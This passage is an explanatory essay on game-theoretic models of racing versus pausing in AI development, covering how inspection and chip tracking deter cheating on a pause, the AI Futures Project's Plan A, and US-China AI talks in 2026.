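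Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If safety advanced at 0.75 of full speed and the hazard were constant, they would fall to 0.025 and 0.075. A discovery that made advanced systems less dangerous without speeding up later safety work would lower the hazard but not the thresholds. It could take the hazard from 0.06 to 0.04, where pacing collapses. This fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that a modest improvement in safety can tempt rivals to take more risks.

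### A leader that lets itself be caught

When one company is ahead, the follower races in both patterns. The danger depends only on the most capable system, so the follower can increase its profits without increasing the risk. The leader's speed does change the risk, which gives it a reason to wait. (The assumption suits loss of control better than misuse, since a follower that publishes weights can do harm from behind.)

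Whether the leader waits depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly level with safety. If it races, its future is worth 0.345 for each unit of current profit. If it paces until the follower catches up and both then pace, the same formulas give 0.370. If the follower catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, less than if it had never slowed down. So the leader accepts parity only if it believes its rival will then stop racing, which it can find out only after giving up its lead.

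If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing regardless, because a pause would mean giving up years of growth while its existing systems stayed dangerous. Rivals would therefore find it easier to start pacing development early. This conclusion is weaker if most of the danger comes from training new systems, because a late pause would then remove much of the risk at once.

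### Progress that a rival can't see

These results assume that each company always knows the other's capability. Real companies have models that outsiders haven't seen, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A company that breaks its promise can race for the whole delay before its rival notices. If the delay is six months and developing safely is half as fast as racing, the company gains a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed, and keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

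In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the invented numbers above, the longest tolerable delay is about eight months at a constant hazard of 0.06 and about four years at 0.10. Above 0.15, any delay is tolerable because each company would slow down anyway. Openness therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make a slowdown worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. That would help with OpenAI's complaint that it had to decide on a pause without knowing what other laboratories were doing. The Chinese and American governments seem less likely to give each other's inspectors the same access.

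The paper models companies, though it suggests the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that cares about harm to its people as well as lost profits should find pacing more attractive than these companies do. But governments also care about dominance, which the model leaves out. If the first state to build superintelligence could impose its will on the others, racing would be more attractive than these thresholds imply.

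### An agreement with a clock

Gan applies the catch-up time to a pause that two countries have already started. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays fixed, but their compute keeps growing. In the main example, it doubles every six months, which doubles their capacity for research every year. A country that cheats late in the pause can therefore advance much faster than one that cheats on the first day. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the still-paused leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later.

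The countries pay for monitoring. If it uncovers a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its research and the race resumes. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

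As the catch-up time shrinks, monitors have to look harder to reach 32% within it, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
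| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The gap in capability does not change in a way that would explain the collapse.

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose, so it is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and strategic control. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The agreement would hold only to month 10.9 if there were a two-month delay between discovering a breakout and restarting research, or if compute doubled every three months. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of these dates, because it requires only that compute keeps growing.

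The example also sets a low standard for deterrence. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut this to 10%, a government would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That would cost 5.2, but the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Many governments would probably want a rate closer to 10%, so monitoring would have to become much cheaper.

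Gan also makes the example too pessimistic by assuming that a leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader still reaches the final milestone after the leader does, because the leader restarts after 36 months and moves faster than the follower. The breakout therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead.

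A very dangerous race can also weaken the agreement. If restarting would probably end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and the rival knows this. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if the countries race from the start. With that risk, the threat to restart isn't believable until after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger always favours restraint. The difference is that their companies can stop at any time, whereas a cheater in Gan's game has to carry on to the end.

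### When neither side is ahead

Between equals, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the catch-up time is zero. What matters is how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Let *D* be that lead, measured by the progress that a full-speed programme would have made in *D* months if there had been no pause. With research capacity doubling every 12 months, Gan's formula for the last month in which the agreement holds is

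12 × log₂[(2^(*D*/12) − 1) / (2^(6.89/12) − 1)]

where 6.89 months is the shortest window that the countries can afford to monitor. If *D* is 12, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is about 0.489. The ratio is 2.05, its logarithm to base 2 is 1.03, and the agreement holds to month 12.4. If *D* is 6, the top is only 0.414. The result is negative, so the agreement can't hold even on the first day. If only a lead of 18 months is decisive, it holds to month 22.8.

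Whether equals can agree to pause therefore depends on how fast AI will advance, which is disputed. If Aschenbrenner is right about an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead is plenty to gain a decisive advantage, and the equals in this example would not keep to a pause. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, a rival would need a much longer lead, and the other side would have time to catch it.

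A follower with more compute creates the same difficulty before it reaches parity. The follower in the main example relies mostly on copying, which slows down as the gap closes. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the assumed cost, but both would if monitoring cost half as much.

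### Equal stakes, unequal time

Parity thus has opposing effects. Goldstein and Salib argue that near equals have the most reason to call off a race, because neither can be confident of winning. Gan's game supports this argument. If each country expects half of the strategic control that a race would bring, both gain equally from avoiding it. If one expects 55% and the other 45%, the weaker country gains less from the agreement and has more to gain from cheating. Under the formula, for otherwise equal rivals with *D* at 12, this difference shortens the agreement from about 12.4 months to 6.8.

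But the same equality leaves less time to detect cheating, and as compute grows, a secret project gains more in the same time. A lead that takes a secret project 12 months to build at the start of the pause takes 3.9 months two years later.

So near equals most need to settle how they will handle new chips, since the agreement's remaining time shrinks only while compute grows. If both stopped adding compute when the pause began, the follower in the main example would need more than 12 months to catch up however late it cheated, and the agreement wouldn't run out. They could also schedule a restart before the window becomes too short. Gan suggests requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifying that too. In the main example, this makes the agreement valuable enough to last to month 25.5.

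### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could count chips and visit large data centres fairly easily. It would be harder to find out what the chips are used for, since the same chips can serve customers or train a more capable model. Inspectors would have to examine records of training runs, which contain secrets that developers want to keep from each other.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the compute used in training, enforced by tracking chips. It accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead, but argues that racing would be worse.

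Even imperfect chip tracking could give an agreement between equals time to work. In the calculation for equals, Gan assumes that the cheater secretly uses as much compute as an open, full-speed programme would, and on that assumption the agreement couldn't last a day. If inspectors could limit the cheater to 1.5% of that amount, then by the same equations it would need about 26 months to build a six-month lead, even if its hidden compute grew as fast as everyone else's.

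Chip tracking gives a leader less protection against a follower that can copy. In Gan's main example, the follower catches up in 12 months even though its own research contributes only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. A leader would also have to protect its methods and model weights. Both countries would have to monitor what declared data centres do as well as where they are, because neither would be safe if the other could train secretly on chips that inspectors had already counted.

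### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

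Under the agreement, each country would declare its compute and regulate its own companies. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. According to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

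The summary adds that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That is reassuring only while the open projects are advancing, because during a pause the secret project would just have to pass the level they had reached.

Five years is also long on Gan's timeline. If compute kept doubling every six months, research capacity would be 32 times as large by the end of the pause. A secret programme using as much compute as an open one could then make progress that originally took 12 months in about 16 days. With 1.5% of that compute, it would need about four months.

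Plan A proposes to solve this by making the growth in compute reversible. If the deal broke down, the countries would destroy the chips they had added since signing it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they might build these centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. This would remove much of the advantage of breaking out late, provided the other side noticed in time. But each government would have to give its main rival the power to shut down a growing part of its economy, and a false alarm could be very expensive.

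Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspectors can show whether a country has broken its obligations but can't give it a reason to keep accepting those obligations as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes the claim that the system wouldn't require trust, because countries would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, who might be spies. Japan's departure from the naval treaties supports his first point, since the other powers knew well enough what Japan was doing but could not make it stay.

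His second point is less damaging. An agreement can work with some trust if cheating is slow and the losses are limited, and in Gan's example a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average. The lack of working equipment is a more immediate problem. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief outline of the proposal, gives one to two years for developing them. For an agreement in 2029, the two governments would have to start by 2027 or 2028, before either had agreed to pause anything.

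### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to talk. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. They also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which is promised "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

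On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November. Reports of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the presidents' own conversation was the promised exchange.

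The clearest result was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described would go further than the 2024 one, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how the other could check what happens inside its armed forces.

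In its account of the summit, China also promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI technology days earlier. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

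None of this slows AI development or lets either country see how fast the other is moving. An incident channel is useful after an accident, but a country secretly breaking an agreement wouldn't use it to confess. Sharing test methods may help more. It could speed up safety research in both countries, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and give the two governments a common way to measure capability before they try to limit it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Each country can begin working on safety at home without inspecting the other.

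A verified pause looks much further away, partly because of how US President Trump describes the contest. He said on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News. That belief makes an agreement harder to keep because it raises the reward for breaking it. If both countries in Gan's main example valued strategic control twice as highly, the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 18.9.
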